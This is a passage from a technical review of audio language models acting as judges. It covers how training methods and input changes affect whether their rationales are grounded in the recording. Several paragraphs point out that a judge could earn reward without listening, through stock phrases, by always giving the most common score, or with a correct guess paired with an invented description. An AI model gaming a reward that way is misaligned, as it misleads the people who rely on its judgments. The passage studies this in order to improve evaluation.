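Zhang and colleagues independently tested the AHA training by removing single sounds from mixtures, and found no change in how well the model's evidence was ordered. Among questions that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered correctly both with and without the training, 3.1% failed their ordering test in each case. Accuracy on sounds that were present fell from 78.6% to 72.0% with the training. This may be because the model had become more reluctant to report any sound, although that fits badly with Chen and colleagues'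 test, where it omitted fewer sounds.

*Audio Hallucination Attacks*, a separate project also called AHA, tries to prevent such reluctance. Its training set has 120,000 preference pairs, and in some of them the rejected answer leaves out a sound that is in the recording. Methods that adjust the output without training are less dependable. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) reports that one of them, MTI, caused every model tested to make more errors on questions with false premises about the recording.

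### Keeping attention on the sound during long reasoning

In *Escape the Language Prior*, Xiao, Shao and colleagues (2026) address another way a model's reasons can stop reflecting the recording. As Qwen3-Omni-Thinking writes a long chain of thought, its attention to the audio positions falls towards zero. They argue that the model then works from its own summary of the sound, so any error in the summary can grow.

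Their method, modality-aware policy optimisation, adds two things to GRPO. It gives more weight to tokens for which the audio changes the model's uncertainty, measured as

$$\Delta h_t = H(\text{next token} \mid \text{text only}) - H(\text{next token} \mid \text{text and audio})$$

where *H* is entropy, which is high when the model is unsure. It also adds a penalty of −log(*a*) for nouns and other content words, where *a* is the attention to the audio. If *a* is 0.5 the penalty is 0.7, and if *a* is 0.01 it is 4.6. Words near the end count more, as do words for which the audio made little difference to the entropy.

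Both measures can miss what they are meant to detect. Suppose that from the text alone the next word is "happy" with 90% probability and "sad" with 10%, and that adding the recording reverses these probabilities. The sound has changed the most likely word, but the entropy is 0.33 in both cases, so Δ*h* is zero and the token gets the lowest weight. Measuring the distance between the two distributions would avoid this.

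Attention is also an imperfect sign that a model is using the audio. The method counts only the attention head in each layer that attends most to the audio, so one head could be enough to avoid the penalty even if later layers didn't use its output. Low attention late in the reasoning may be harmless if the model has already copied the relevant audio information into earlier positions.

The reward has three parts, with weights of 2 for a correct answer, 1 for the right format and 1 for consistent reasoning, which a language model checks. As with Step-Audio-R1's reward, a correct guess with an invented description could earn the maximum score.

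With full fine-tuning on the same data, the new method averaged 73.3% on four benchmarks, and ordinary GRPO averaged 71.0%. In a smaller experiment, the token weights added 1.0 point and the attention penalty another 0.9. The model answered more questions correctly, but benchmark scores can't show whether its chains of thought describe the recordings more truthfully. Training used 32 Nvidia H20 GPUs and required an extra text-only calculation for every answer.

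### Checking the parts of a quality report

Step-Audio-R1's training selected reasoning that mentioned acoustic features, whether or not those features were in the recording. In *Calibration-Reasoning Framework for Descriptive Speech Quality Assessment*, Kostenok, Salzmann and Cernak (2026) compare what the judge writes with listeners' annotations. Their data come from QualiSpeech, in which listeners scored noise, distortion, naturalness and other qualities from 1 to 5. They also described noises, distortions and unnatural pauses, and marked when these occurred.

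In the calibration stage, Audio Flamingo 3 learns to predict the scores, and its audio encoder is trained too. In the reasoning stage, it writes a full report and GRPO rewards each part. One version of the reward gives 1 point for each score that exactly matches the listeners' and, for each description,

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\left(\cos(e_{\text{written}}, e_{\text{reference}}) + 1\right)$$

where each *e* is a vector representing the meaning of a description. In the other version, the text model Qwen3 grades each part.

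A judge could collect some of this reward without listening. If listeners gave 60% of recordings a 4 for naturalness, always answering 4 would earn the point 60% of the time. A stock phrase like "faint background hiss" would be fairly close in meaning to many descriptions of noise. The two formulas also have no separate term for timing, and Qwen3 can't listen to the recording to check a claim.

With Qwen3's grades, the predicted overall scores correlated with listeners' scores at 0.76, compared with 0.71 after calibration alone and 0.68 for SQ-LLM. Whether the judge located problems correctly is more relevant here. The location score is the time shared by the judge's and listeners' intervals, divided by the total time the two intervals cover together. If the judge reports noise from 2 to 5 seconds and listeners marked 3 to 6, the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

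| Judge | Noise | Distortion | Unnatural pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQ-LLM | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Calibration only | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Calibration and reasoning | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.47 |

The model had made most of its improvement over SQ-LLM by the end of calibration. Its brief descriptions of noise and distortion matched the listeners' better before the reasoning stage than after it (0.85 against 0.75 for noise, and 0.90 against 0.85 for distortion). But the calibrated model couldn't write full reports without reasoning training. The high scores for distortion may partly reflect how long the distortion lasts, because always answering "throughout" scores 0.8 if the distortion fills 80% of the clip.

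Of the training methods here, this one comes closest to showing that rationales became more accurate, because it compares specific claims with what listeners heard. That comparison tests whether a rationale is grounded in the audio, but testing whether it is faithful to how the model reached its score would require removing the noise the rationale mentions and checking whether the score improves. Training the encoder also takes more compute, and Kostenok and colleagues warn that the method may do poorly on types of distortion missing from QualiSpeech.

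### What users of a judge can change

Most users can't retrain a judge, but they can change its input. Researchers have directly compared some of these changes, and others are recommendations based on known biases.

| Change | Evidence | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the clips | Tested by Park and colleagues and by Manakul and colleagues | Twice as many calls, and many ties |
| Withhold suggested labels | Tested by Park and colleagues | Loses the benefit of accurate labels |
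| Match the clips' loudness | Recommended, because judges preferred louder copies | Wrong if loudness is part of the question |
| Trim silence at the ends | Recommended, because UniSRM rejected padded clips | Wrong if response time matters |
| Ask for a time-stamped cue | Recommended, with some support from trained judges | Judges can invent times too |

Swapping the order is most useful if the engineer keeps only the verdicts that stay the same after the swap. For Gemini 3 Flash, those verdicts were more accurate than its verdicts overall.

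Withholding labels stops a judge from copying wrong ones. If a specialist classifier is more accurate than the judge, an engineer can still use its label, but should report it as the classifier's output and not ask the judge to explain it.

Matching loudness takes little effort, but it may not remove much of the problem. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled every edited clip to the loudness of the original mixture, failures still rose by 2.9 percentage points as competing sounds got louder, compared with 3.5 points without rescaling. Trimming should remove only audio before the first word and after the last, because pauses inside a sentence are acoustic evidence.

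Changing the instructions has mixed results. Telling Gemini 3 Pro to focus on tone made it better at choosing a suitable reply, and having it name the emotion first helped more. But *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) reports that prompting voice systems to attend to vocal delivery helped only partially and inconsistently. Models still couldn't detect pain in neutral sentences when Li and colleagues gave them a reference recording of the same speaker, but written measurements of the sound helped Gemini 3.1 Pro compare two clips.

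An engineer can test a reason that cites a specific time in a clip. Suppose a judge model picks the first of two clips and gives "a click at 3.2 seconds" in the second as its reason. The engineer listens at that point and, if the click is there, removes it and runs the comparison again. An equally short edit elsewhere in the clip shows whether the editing itself changes the verdict. If only removing the click changes it, the reason was both grounded and faithful. To test a claim about the pace of a whole clip, the engineer can measure the words per second and then edit the speed.
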